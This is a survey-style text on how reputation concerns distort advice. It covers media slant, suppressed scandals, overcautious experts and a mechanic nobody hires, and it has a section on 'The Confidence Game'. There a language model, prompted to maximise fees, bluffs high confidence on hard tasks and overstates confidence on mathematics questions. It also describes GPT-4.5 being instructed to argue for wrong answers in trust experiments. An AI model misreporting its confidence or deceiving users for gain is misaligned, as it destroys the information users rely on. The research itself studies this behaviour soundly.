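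If readers never learn the truth, therefore, an ordinary outlet gains by changing some of its unwelcome findings. In the most informative equilibrium, it changes 8 of the 38, or 21%. It then reports the favoured answer 70 times in 100, as often as a high-quality outlet does, so neither answer affects its reputation.

Checking makes slanting reports risky, because a false report proves that the outlet is ordinary. Suppose the outlet shares its readers' initial belief. After a finding that contradicts that belief, the outlet is still 63% sure that the finding is right, so it does best to report what it found if readers always learn the truth. If its payoff is proportional to its reputation, a detection rate of 20% reduces the slant from 21% to about 11%, and a rate above 38% removes it.

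Ottaviani and Sørensen's analysts conformed even though investors always learned the truth, because the popular forecast was their best guess. Checking encourages an advisor to report its best guess. That guess reveals the advisor's evidence only if the evidence is strong enough to change what the advisor would otherwise have guessed.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found some support for their prediction. Weather reports, which the audience can soon check, show relatively little bias, and local sports columnists do not excessively favour their home teams in their forecasts. Before the 2000 US election, television news treated Bush and Gore more equally in markets with more competition, where a rival was more likely to expose a distorted report. These comparisons fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of checking, because weather audiences may also care less about hearing a particular answer.

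### When only publication leads to a check

In this model, readers are equally likely to learn the truth whichever answer the outlet reports. Scandals are different because publishing a story about one can prompt a court case or official inquiry that settles whether the story is true. If no newspaper publishes it, the public may never know there was anything to check.

Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2015), in *A Theory of Media Self-Silence*, give the example of *Newsweek*, which held back its reporter's story about Monica Lewinsky in January 1998. The much less influential *Drudge Report* published it. *Newsweek*'s editor later explained that an error could have been "a mortal blow to Newsweek's reputation". *The New Yorker* also declined an article by Seymour Hersh about the killing of Osama bin Laden, which the *London Review of Books* then published. Editors who didn't care about their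 reputation might also have rejected these stories if they doubted the sources, so the examples illustrate the theory but don't test it.

*Reputation and news suppression in the media industry* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2018) analyses a newspaper that can either publish a scandal or fill the space with routine news. A high-quality newspaper always knows whether the scandal is real and reports accordingly. Suppose the scandal has a 50% chance of being real, an ordinary newspaper's evidence is right 80% of the time, and readers are 80% sure that the newspaper is high-quality.

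If readers expect honesty, printing routine news leaves the newspaper's reputation at 80%. If a check is certain to follow publication, a scandal story that proves true raises the reputation to 83%, and one that proves false reduces it to zero. An ordinary newspaper with evidence of a scandal therefore expects a reputation of 67% if it publishes (0.8 × 83%), so it does better to print routine news. Readers would expect a check to leave the newspaper's reputation unchanged on average, because they think it is probably the kind that is never wrong, but an ordinary newspaper knows it is not that kind and so expects its reputation to fall.

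Silence then becomes a little suspicious, which limits how much the newspaper suppresses. In equilibrium, it suppresses about 9% of the scandals it has evidence for if the chance of a check is 20%, 23% if it is 50%, and half if a check is certain. A newspaper with a better reputation suppresses more. When a check is certain, a newspaper with a reputation of 50% suppresses one scandal in eight, while one with a reputation of 90% suppresses them all.

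More checking therefore has the opposite effect to the one Gentzkow and Shapiro found, because here the newspaper can avoid a check by staying silent. Competition helps if rivals may uncover what a newspaper left out. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez show that an ordinary newspaper publishes every scandal it has evidence for if the accuracy of its evidence exceeds this ratio:

chance of a check after publishing / (chance after publishing + chance after silence)

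If readers learn the truth 60% of the time after publication and 20% of the time after silence, the ratio is 75%, so the newspaper in the example would suppress nothing. This isn't necessarily better for the public, because some silence can help if publishing a false scandal does much more harm than missing a real one.

### Caution that rises with reputation

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) studies an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one, such as an established treatment or a new procedure. If users try the risky option, they learn whether it succeeds. The safe option reveals nothing about the expert, so it leaves the expert's reputation unchanged.

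An expert who cares only about reputation recommends the risky option if its chance of success is at least:

loss from a failure / (gain from a success + loss from a failure)

The user's rule for acting on advice has the same form, with time or money in place of reputation.

Suppose a good expert's risky recommendations succeed 90% of the time and a poor expert's 60%, and treat these rates as fixed. If users are 50% sure that the expert is good, a success raises the expert's reputation by 10 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 30. The expert will recommend the risky option only if its chance of success is at least 30/40, or 75%. At a reputation of 90%, a success raises it by only 3.1 points and a failure lowers it by 20.8, so the required chance rises to 87%. A highly regarded expert would therefore reject a procedure with an 80% chance of success that a less highly regarded expert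 would recommend.

The result depends on how revealing failures are compared with successes. If p is the required chance of success, caution rises with reputation as long as:

p × change in the gain from a success ≤ (1 − p) × change in the loss from a failure

Both changes are measured as reputation rises. In the example, a failure takes fewer points from the well-regarded expert than from the other expert, but the gain from a success shrinks by much more than the loss does. The condition can fail if successes become much more revealing at high reputations, in which case the most respected experts would take the most risks.

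Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that respected experts are cautious because users follow their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible. Their formula does not support this explanation, because the chance that users follow the advice multiplies the gain and the loss equally and so cancels out. In this model, checking risky advice more often does not change what the expert recommends, but a bonus for success does. At a reputation of 90%, a bonus worth 3.8 points of reputation would bring the required chance of success back down to 75%.

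A large penalty for failure can also discourage dishonest advice. Câmara, Jia and Raffiee (2022), in *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations*, model advisers who gain personally if a firm hires their candidate. They assume that a discovered lie hurts an adviser with a better reputation more, and find that highly regarded advisers lie less. Advisers with poor reputations have little to lose and lie more, which tends to lower their reputations further. But a heavier penalty can also deter an honest expert from recommending a risk worth taking.

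### When users' effort makes failure more revealing

In Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Endogenous Vindication* (an earlier version circulated in 2025 under another title), users themselves affect how much a failure reveals. For example, an engineer assesses whether a project is sound, and the client cannot start without the engineer's certificate. The engineer can issue a certificate only after a favourable assessment, and may withhold it even then. A project that goes ahead succeeds only if it is sound and the client puts enough effort into it.

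When a project fails, the engineer's assessment is a more likely cause if the client worked hard than if the client made little effort, because low effort can also cause failure. Suppose favourable assessments are right 90% of the time for a good engineer and 60% for a poor one, and the public is 50% sure that this engineer is good. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 40% chance of success, a failure lowers the engineer's reputation to 46%. If greater effort raises that chance to 80%, a failure lowers the engineer's reputation to 35%. A success raises the engineer's reputation to 60% in both cases, because only sound projects succeed.

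The engineer does not know their own ability either, so they expect their reputation to stay at 50% on average. But their wages from routine work depend on that reputation, and they dislike risking that income. They also want the client to do well. If effort becomes less burdensome, the client works harder and the project is worth more, but issuing the certificate becomes riskier for the engineer.

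Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that the added risk can outweigh the added benefit. However patient the engineer is, in some cases making effort easier for the client leads the engineer to withhold certificates forever when they would otherwise have issued them. Lowering the fixed cost of starting a project never has this effect, because it does not change how hard the client works or what can be learned from a failure.

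The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is common. The cases it constructs may require strong career concerns and a strong dislike of risk. The engineer can stop the project only because the client needs the certificate. If the client could go ahead without it, doing so would still produce evidence about the project.

If independent reports on the engineer's routine work occasionally become public, people will eventually learn the engineer's ability, but this can take a long time. If a report appears in one period out of a hundred and the engineer would otherwise stay silent, the first certified project comes after at least a hundred periods on average. In the meantime, clients lose the value of the projects they could have carried out.

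### Honest advisors who avoid suspicious advice

The experts discussed so far worry about looking incompetent, but the honest advisor in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) worries about looking biased. In one example, a financial advisor may want to help an investor or may want to get rid of surplus stock. The advisor has imperfect information about the stock, and the investor later learns how it performed. The two then face a second decision.

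Suppose the adviser's information is right 80% of the time, the stock is equally likely to do well or badly, and the investor is 80% sure that the adviser is honest. A biased adviser always recommends the stock. If honest advisers report what they know, advice not to buy proves that the adviser is honest. After a recommendation to buy, the investor's confidence that the adviser is honest falls to 76% if the stock does well and to 44% if it does badly. The adviser loses reputation even after a correct recommendation because biased advisers recommend the stock more often.

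An honest adviser who thinks the stock is good must therefore choose between helping the investor now and being believed later. The adviser may lie and advise against buying, even though they want to be believed only so that they can give good advice. As more honest advisers advise against buying, that advice becomes less informative, so the lie does less immediate harm. Biased advisers also have less reason to recommend the stock, because investors give the advice less weight and the recommendation does more damage to the adviser's reputation. If the second decision is important enough compared with the first, the only equilibrium in the first period is babbling, in which the advice conveys no information.

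The investor already learns the truth every time in this model, so more detection cannot solve the problem. Checking does slightly reduce the penalty for recommending the stock. With the numbers above, an honest adviser who recommends it can expect a reputation of 70% if the investor later checks the result and 67% if the investor never does, but advice not to buy earns a reputation of 100%.

Either of two changes to the assumptions would make honesty possible. If advisers had perfect information, investors could treat any wrong recommendation as proof of bias, so advisers who cared enough about the future would tell the truth. If the biased adviser were instead like Sobel's enemy, who wants the user to do the wrong thing whatever the true state is, no particular recommendation would look suspicious.

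According to Morris, concern for reputation can make biased advisers more truthful, and users can learn which advisers to trust. These benefits may be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the circumstances, so Morris does not conclude that users should ignore reputation. Honest advice is certain to disappear entirely only when the current decision matters much less than later ones.

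### The mechanic nobody hires

In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) show that concern for reputation can destroy all the value of a relationship. In their example, a mechanic serves one motorist after another. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done but do not learn whether they were needed.

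Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. A good mechanic has the same gains and losses as the motorist. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, even though half of the cars need only a tune-up, so hiring him is worth −0.5 to the motorist on average. If good mechanics are honest, motorists should hire a mechanic as long as the chance that he is bad is at most two thirds.

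Motorists start out 10% sure that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad:

| Engines replaced in a row | Probability that the mechanic is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |

Nobody will hire a mechanic who has replaced five engines in a row. Suppose a good mechanic has replaced four, and the next car also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 now and loses all his future business. If he does a tune-up, he loses 2 now but proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. Under the condition in *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), he will do the tune-up if his discount factor is above 0.75.

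Motorists can foresee that after four replacements even a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That is the wrong repair half of the time, which makes him as bad a choice as a bad mechanic, so nobody hires him after four replacements. A fourth replacement would therefore end his business, so a good mechanic who has done three has the same reason to avoid another. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first motorist, who also stays away.

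The mechanic therefore gets no customers, even though motorists are 90% sure that he is good and he wants to repair every car correctly. Fear that his first five customers will all need new engines is enough to ruin the business, although this would happen only 1 time in 32 if he were honest.

This argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, a good mechanic may get some work, but Ely and Välimäki prove that his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

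*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the features that cause the problem. Users can stay away, and if they do, they learn nothing more about the advisor. Any conduct that would persuade users to consult the advisor might also make the advisor look bad, and the advisor can reduce that risk by doing something that does not serve users. The problem persists even if motorists also learn how the repairs turned out, unless that information is perfectly accurate.

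This loss can be avoided in several ways. In the example, motorists would always be willing to hire if at least a third of mechanics were honest regardless of the effect on their reputation. A mechanic could also prove that he was good without doing the wrong repair if he could give customers a large enough gift. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable if customers, like the mechanic, have long-run objectives. Such customers have a reason to accept some risk now to learn whether the mechanic is good.

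### When more detection helps and when it harms

Checking more of an advisor's answers helps when users also check the safe answer the advisor might give to avoid being caught in a mistake. It can do harm when users check only the more useful or daring answer. It does little when users distrust the advisor for giving certain advice, because even a correct answer can then look suspicious.

| Model | What users detect | Who loses reputation | Distortion | Effect of more detection |
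|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Whether a report was true, whichever answer it gave | Without checks, outlets that contradict their readers; with checks, outlets that were wrong | Slant towards readers' beliefs | Helps: slant falls and can disappear |
| Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez | Whether a published scandal was true | Mainly newspapers that publish a false scandal | Silence about true scandals | Harms if only publication leads to a check; helps if it can also expose silence |
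| Lukyanov and Vlasova, on risky advice | Whether a risky option succeeded | Experts whose risky advice fails | Too much caution, often greatest among respected experts | More frequent checks change nothing; more revealing failures increase caution |
| Lukyanov and Vlasova, on certificates | Whether a certified project succeeded | Engineers whose projects fail, especially after the client worked hard | Withholding of favourable assessments | More revealing failures can end advice; outside reports eventually reveal ability |
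| Morris | How the recommended stock performed | Advisers who recommend what a biased adviser would, even if they are right | Honest advisers recommend the opposite | Softens the penalty but does not remove it |
| Ely and Välimäki | Which repairs the mechanic did, but not whether they were needed | Mechanics who replace several engines in a row | Needless tune-ups, then no customers | Does not solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate |

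## A model of AI confidence reports, and a language model that played it

Ely and Välimäki's motorists learn nothing about a mechanic they do not hire. Similarly, the user of an AI agent can find out whether it would do a task well only by giving it the task. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal and colleagues analysed an agent that reports its confidence before the user decides whether to delegate. They then had a language model play the agent and recorded what it reported.

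### The agent's report and the user's choice

Their example is a software engineer with a series of features to build. The engineer can build each one personally, which always works but takes effort, or pay a smaller fee to delegate it to an AI coding agent. The engineer owes the fee even if the agent fails.

The user cannot observe the agent's ability or honesty. Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, and agents of high ability get easy tasks more often. The agent knows its exact chance of success on each task and reports either the high figure or the low one. An honest agent reports the true figure, while a strategic agent chooses its reports to maximise its fees over two tasks.

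Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If a finished task is worth 1 to the user, the effort of doing it costs 0.5 and the fee is 0.1, the user should delegate when the chance of success is at least:

1 − (effort − fee) / value of the task = 1 − 0.4 = 60%

The user sees results only for delegated tasks, so an agent that expects to fail can avoid producing evidence against itself by admitting low confidence. Those results also don't show for certain whether the agent bluffed, since honest agents fail on 10% of easy tasks and 30% of bluffs succeed.

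### How much a confident report is worth

Suppose that strategic agents report high confidence on every task. High reports then come from all the easy tasks and from the hard tasks of strategic agents. Arghal and colleagues define the *trust index* as the odds that a high report concerns an easy task when strategic agents behave this way. If the user's beliefs about honesty and ability are independent, it equals:

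trust index = odds of an easy task / (1 − probability that the agent is honest)

The odds of an easy task depend on the agent's mean ability, which is the share of tasks the user expects to be easy. To make delegation worthwhile, the index must reach:

(threshold − chance on a hard task) / (chance on an easy task − threshold) = (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 1

Suppose a user is only 20% sure that the agent is honest and estimates its mean ability at 0.6. Out of 100 tasks, 60 are easy and produce high reports. Of the 40 hard tasks, 32 go to strategic agents, which also report high. The index is therefore 60/32, or 1.875. A task with a high report has a 69% chance of success, so the user should delegate it.

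If mean ability is 0.3, there are 56 bluffs against 30 easy tasks. The index is about 0.54 and the chance of success is 51%, so the user should do the work themselves whatever the agent reports. At this level of ability, the user should trust the agent only if they are at least 57% sure that it is honest. If mean ability is 0.5 or more, the user should act on a high report even if the agent is certainly strategic.

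### Why honest reporting unravels

The proof that honest reporting is never an equilibrium starts by assuming that users believe every report. They then infer from a high report that the task is easy, and they learn nothing more about the agent's type from the result. The agent's future therefore depends only on what it reports, so a strategic agent has the same reasons to report high on a hard task as on an easy one. It would report differently on the two tasks only if it were indifferent between the reports.

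The agent prefers to report high confidence, because a high report earns a fee and improves its reputation for ability. Suppose that 80% of tasks are easy for high-ability agents and 20% are easy for low-ability ones. A user who is two thirds sure that the agent has high ability will estimate its mean ability at 0.6, as in the first example. If this user expects honesty, a low report reduces the user's probability of high ability to one third and the trust index to 0.83. A low report would cost the agent this fee and the next one.

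### When one failure ends delegation

Once strategic agents bluff, a failure becomes evidence against both honesty and ability. Suppose they bluff on every hard task, and the same user starts out thinking the agent has a 20% chance of being honest and a 67% chance of having high ability. After a high report and a failure, these probabilities fall to 4% and 45%. The user would now expect only 58.5% of tasks with high reports to succeed. That is just below the 60% required, so the user stops delegating, even though they still think the agent has a roughly even chance of having high ability.

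A success raises the probability of high ability to 81% but lowers the probability of honesty to 17%. The probability of honesty falls because strategic agents report high confidence more often than honest ones, so a high-confidence report is itself evidence against honesty.

Arghal and colleagues divide the beliefs at which users act on high reports into three regions, based on how one delegated task affects the agent's reputation. The examples below use the same success rates and abilities. After an outcome, beliefs about honesty and ability are no longer independent, so the index must be calculated from the probabilities of all four types of agent.

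| Region | User's starting belief | Index at the start | After a failure | After a success | When a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 50% honest, mean ability 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.09 | 3.9 | Always |
| Fragile | 20% honest, mean ability 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 2.5 | If the present fee matters more than 0.7 times as much as the next one |
| Exposed | 75% honest, mean ability 0.215 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | If the present fee matters more than the next one |

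In the fragile region, a single failure ends delegation. A failure in the robust region only lowers trust, so the risk of failing doesn't deter the agent from bluffing.

The exposed region is odder, because reporting high confidence lowers the user's trust in the agent even if the agent then succeeds. An agent of such low ability seldom has an easy task, so when it reports high confidence, the user doubts its honesty. The report alone lowers the user's estimate of the probability that the agent is honest from 75% to 39%, and a success raises it only to 58%.

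### Why users forgive at random

In the fragile region, a bluff earns a fee now but has a 70% chance of failing and losing the next fee. If the agent gives the present fee less than 0.7 times the weight of the next one, bluffing every time isn't worthwhile. Never bluffing is not an equilibrium either, because users would then excuse every failure.

The agent therefore bluffs on some hard tasks, about 70% of them in the example. At that rate, one failure brings the trust index to exactly 1, so the user neither gains nor loses by delegating again. The user does so with probability:

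1 − (weight of the present fee / weight of the next fee) / chance that a bluff fails

If the present fee has 0.35 times the weight of the next one, the user forgives half of all failures. A bluff succeeds 30% of the time and fails but is forgiven another 35%, so the agent has a 65% chance of earning the next fee. If the next fee counts as 1, a bluff is worth 0.35 now plus 0.65 later on average. The total is 1, the same as the agent would get by admitting low confidence and keeping the user's trust.

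A more patient agent, for whom the present fee has 0.14 times the weight of the next one, gets forgiveness 80% of the time but still bluffs on 70% of hard tasks. The bluffing rate has to keep the user indifferent, so it depends on the user's beliefs and not on the agent's patience. The forgiveness rate does change with the agent's patience, because it has to keep the agent indifferent. Sobel's enemy and its user also randomise to keep each other indifferent.

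Forgiveness by the toss of a weighted coin could also describe a large population in which half the users stay after a failure and half leave. This may seem less strange than one user deciding at random.

A better reputation leads to more bluffing. If the user in the example were 30% sure that the agent was honest, the agent would bluff on 84% of hard tasks. If the user were more than about 39% sure, it would bluff on all of them. For some beliefs in the fragile region, users would also distrust an agent that admitted low confidence. The agent then bluffs even more often, which makes an admission of low confidence better evidence of honesty.

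### When agents understate their confidence

A strategic agent may also report low confidence on an easy task, but only if users treat a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make this difficult, because they report high on every easy task. Strategic agents can offset this only if users think most agents are strategic, and only by reporting high more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. If 20% of agents are honest, the difference must be at least 25 percentage points. Every equilibrium with understated confidence therefore involves bluffing too.

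### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they described the game, told the model that it was strategic and had high ability, and asked it to maximise its fees. They also gave it the true chance of success for the task, 85% or 15%, so any false report was a bluff rather than an error of self-assessment.

The experiment covered 100 situations, combining 25 sets of user beliefs with four weights on the present fee. In each situation, the language model faced 20 easy and 20 hard tasks. Before every report, it had to estimate the present and future payoffs of both reports it could send. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

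The table compares its bluffing rates with the equilibrium rates. With these success rates, always bluffing pays in the fragile region if the present fee has more than 0.85 times the weight of the next fee.

| Region | | Weight ratio 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Language model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile | Language model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
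| | Equilibrium, on average | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| User distrusts the agent | Language model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |
| | Equilibrium | Any rate | Any rate | Any rate | Any rate |

The averages in the fragile region match closely partly by coincidence. The equilibrium rates for individual beliefs range from 14% to 93%, while the language model's stayed between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once the present fee mattered enough, as the equilibrium requires in the fragile region, but it did the same in the robust region, where it should have bluffed all along.

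The language model's estimates suggest that it held back from bluffing because it underestimated users' trust. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance of delegation at 68% on average. In the robust region, where the next fee was safe, it expected to receive only 44% of that fee. Its choices were consistent with these estimates, since when it expected one report to earn more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. A language model that understood users better might therefore bluff more. The evidence is indirect, though, because the language model wrote its estimates in the same response as its report.

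The rate also depended on the prompt. With four other versions of the prompt, the same language model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks. In a smaller set of situations, it bluffed about 11 percentage points less often when the researchers told it that it had low ability, but ability should make no difference once the agent knows its chance of success.

### Confidence on real mathematics questions

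In a second experiment, the language model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chance of being right. It answered each question once in an ordinary prompt and once inside the game. The results cover 1,088 such pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Ordinary prompt | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
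| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled, but strategic reporting explains only part of the increase. Confidence rose by 3.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Arghal and colleagues could not determine why accuracy fell. They shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers and removed the instruction to reason, but accuracy fell each time.

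The loss of information is clearer evidence of bluffing. Inside the game, the language model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only half as well as outside it, and the model reported complete certainty 56% of the time. When its ordinary confidence was below 60%, it reported 60% or more inside the game in 65% of cases. Some of those increases may be due to chance, since a language model can give different figures when asked the same question twice.

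### What bluffing costs the user

At the first experiment's success rates, a user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it personally, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. Suppose that half of 100 tasks are easy and that every agent is strategic and reports as the language model did. A user who believes the reports gains about 12.3 from delegating easy tasks and loses 12.6 from delegating 28 hard ones. Honest reports would have gained the user 12.5, so bluffing eliminates the whole benefit of having the agent.

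Arghal and colleagues made a fuller calculation over two tasks, using the language model's reporting rates and the mix of honest and strategic agents that users believed in. On average, bluffing cost a trusting user 68% of what honest reports would have gained. They divide this loss into two parts:

- *Information destruction* accounts for 71% of it. This is what a user would still lose by knowing how often agents bluff and responding in the best way, because the user cannot tell which of the confident reports are bluffs.
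- *Exploitation* accounts for the other 29%, which a trusting user could recover by learning how agents report.

Even a fully informed user would therefore lose about 48% of the possible gains. Destroyed information accounts for 59% of the loss when users are 10% sure that the AI is honest, and 95% when they are 90% sure. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's market, correcting the score removed the seller's entire gain from managing it, but here correction recovers less than a third of the loss.

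Knowing how often agents bluff can hurt users who misjudge the agents' ability. If every agent is strategic and more than 73% have high ability, trusting users do better on average than users who allow for bluffing but underestimate how many agents have high ability. If fewer than 64% have high ability, trusting users would be better off without the agent.

The experiment recorded reports only for the first task, so these figures depend on the assumption that strategic agents always bluff when the second task is hard. Two thirds of the trusting user's loss comes from the second task, largely because of that assumption.

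### How far the results reach

The proofs cover two tasks. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second task can represent the rest of a longer relationship, since the agent still chooses between a fee now and the reputation that earns fees later. That is reasonable for a single decision to bluff, but it leaves out what users learn over hundreds of tasks. In the model of Cripps and colleagues, such learning eventually exposes a strategic advisor, even if each error reveals little.

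The user in the game is also short-sighted and never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. A user who planned ahead might sometimes delegate even when the agent reported low confidence, which would make it harder for the agent to use such reports to avoid producing evidence about itself.

In the experiments, the incentive came from the prompt, which said that the language model was "STRATEGIC" and that such an agent's report need not match the truth. The experiments show that the model will bluff for fees when asked to maximise them, but not that assistants bluff without such an instruction. Only one language model took part, and no training rewarded or penalised its reports during the experiments.

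The user was a formula that applied Bayes' rule exactly, so no people took part either. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, well-calibrated confidence scores improved decision accuracy by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by only 2%. Participants were more likely to accept advice given with high confidence, even when it was wrong. These results support the claim that distorted confidence removes much of the value of advice, and suggest that many people are more like the trusting user than the one who corrects for bluffing.

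### Rewarding users for checking

*Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assistant's statement of uncertainty shapes how people come to rely on the assistant, so designers should treat it as a move in a repeated game and not merely as a label. In the paper's framework, the user sees a recommendation with a measure of uncertainty and either accepts it or spends effort to verify it.

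Arghal and colleagues ran a pilot study with 180 participants. Giving participants feedback on every item and scoring their decisions led them to verify more often and reportedly cut their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations roughly in half. The assistant followed a fixed rule for stating its uncertainty, so the pilot does not test whether an agent would bluff less against more careful users. The feedback also showed participants on every item whether the assistant was right, whereas users in *The Confidence Game* learn this only when they delegate.

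### A human advisor who competes with a personal AI

A second source of advice can distort what an advisor says even if the advisor wants the client to get the right answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor whose client may also ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. The advisor can predict the assistant's answer by asking it the same question, but does not know whether the client will consult it.

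Suppose a financial advisor thinks a client should hold 60% of their savings in shares, and an AI assistant recommends 40%. A client who hears both averages the two recommendations, and one who hears only the advisor follows the advisor's. The advisor can recommend 80% if the client always consults the assistant, since the average will then be 60%, and can recommend 60% if the client never does.

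The difficulty arises when the client consults the assistant only some of the time. The advisor wants to minimise the average squared distance between the client's decision and 60%. If the client consults the assistant half of the time, the advisor's best recommendation is 64%, and the client decides on either 64% or 52%. If the client consults it two thirds of the time, the best recommendation is about 67%, and the client decides on either about 67% or about 53%.

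The advisor therefore exaggerates more as clients use AI more often, but the expected error is greatest at an intermediate level of use. If t is the weight clients give the assistant relative to the combined weight of the advisor and their own prior opinion, Liu and Sinchaisri show that the error peaks when the probability of consulting it is:

1 − 1 / (t + 2)

With equal weights and no prior opinion, t is 1 and the peak is at two thirds. When clients trust the assistant more, this probability is higher and the advisor's error is larger at any given level of use.

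An advisor who cannot exaggerate, perhaps because of regulation, can instead pay to become more trusted, for example by getting certified. Greater use of AI makes paying for trust less worthwhile if the assistant already brings clients close to what the advisor wants, and can make it more worthwhile if the assistant leads them further away.

Liu and Sinchaisri hold clients' trust fixed during each decision and assume that clients take the advisor's recommendation as an honest, if imperfect, estimate. An advisor with a reputation to protect would have more reason to limit any distortion. If the right figure turns out to be 60%, a client who remembers hearing 67% will think the advisor less competent, or less honest if the client learns that the advisor knew the right figure.

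## Experiments on how users respond to discovered errors

Most of the models so far assume that users either apply Bayes' rule or follow a fixed rule, such as believing a score as it stands. Experiments measure how much trust people actually withdraw after an error, and several report enough detail to compare that amount with the one Bayes' rule implies.

Older research suggests that people withdraw too much trust from machines, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called *algorithm aversion* in 2015. As *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding, people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and penalise the tools more harshly than they would a human advisor. Other researchers have found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people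 favour algorithms over human judgement.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, point out that people may turn to human judgement after an algorithm errs, even when the algorithm performs well. Someone choosing between the two has reason to switch only if the error makes the algorithm look worse than the person. Still, it could be reasonable to judge a program more harshly than a person for a mistake if the program repeats its mistakes and the person learns from them.

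### Advisors that were always right or always wrong

Cameron Jones and four colleagues report four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

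In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. The helpful advisor was right in all of the first four conversations, the mixed advisor in half, and the unhelpful advisor in none. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer.

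| Experiment | Participants deciding | Their view of the fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 97 | Sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | 140 | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
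| 4, human advisor | 123 | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful advisors more than unhelpful ones. In the first experiment, they followed the mixed advisor at a rate between the other two, but its difference from either could be due to chance. Without feedback, the advisor's record had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, participants followed the unhelpful advisor more often, 48% to 38%, but this difference could also be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer an advisor that is always wrong.

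The other 217 of the third experiment's 420 participants saw only a one-line recommendation with no reasons. With feedback, 25% of them followed a helpful source on the last question and 6% followed an unhelpful one. The advisor's record therefore mattered even without a conversation in which it could build rapport.

### What four errors in a row should do

Participants in the first experiment were about 60% sure of their own answer to the fifth question, so they should have switched to the advisor's answer only if they expected the advisor to be right more than 60% of the time.

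Suppose users initially expected the advisor to be right 80% of the time, and held this belief as firmly as if they had already seen it answer twelve questions. Four errors would lower the expected accuracy to 60% (9.6 right answers out of 16). Someone with months of good experience with AI assistants would have a firmer belief, but could still have reason to switch.

This defence fails if the user considers that the advisor might be giving wrong answers on purpose. An advisor with 80% accuracy gets four questions in a row wrong only 0.16% of the time, while a saboteur always does. A user who initially put the chance of sabotage at just 1% should raise it to 86% after four wrong answers, and should expect the next answer to be right only 11% of the time. If there are two options, the user then has good reason to choose the one the advisor did not recommend. Switching to the advisor's answer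 would make sense only if the user had initially put the chance of sabotage below about 1 in 1,900.

Participants with the unhelpful advisor suspected sabotage. After the experiment, they rated deliberate deception at 5.9 out of 7 as an explanation for its wrong statements, and honest error at 5.7. The similar ratings suggest that they could not tell whether the advisor was dishonest or incompetent. Their opinion of the advisor had fallen much more than their reliance on it. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it on the last question.

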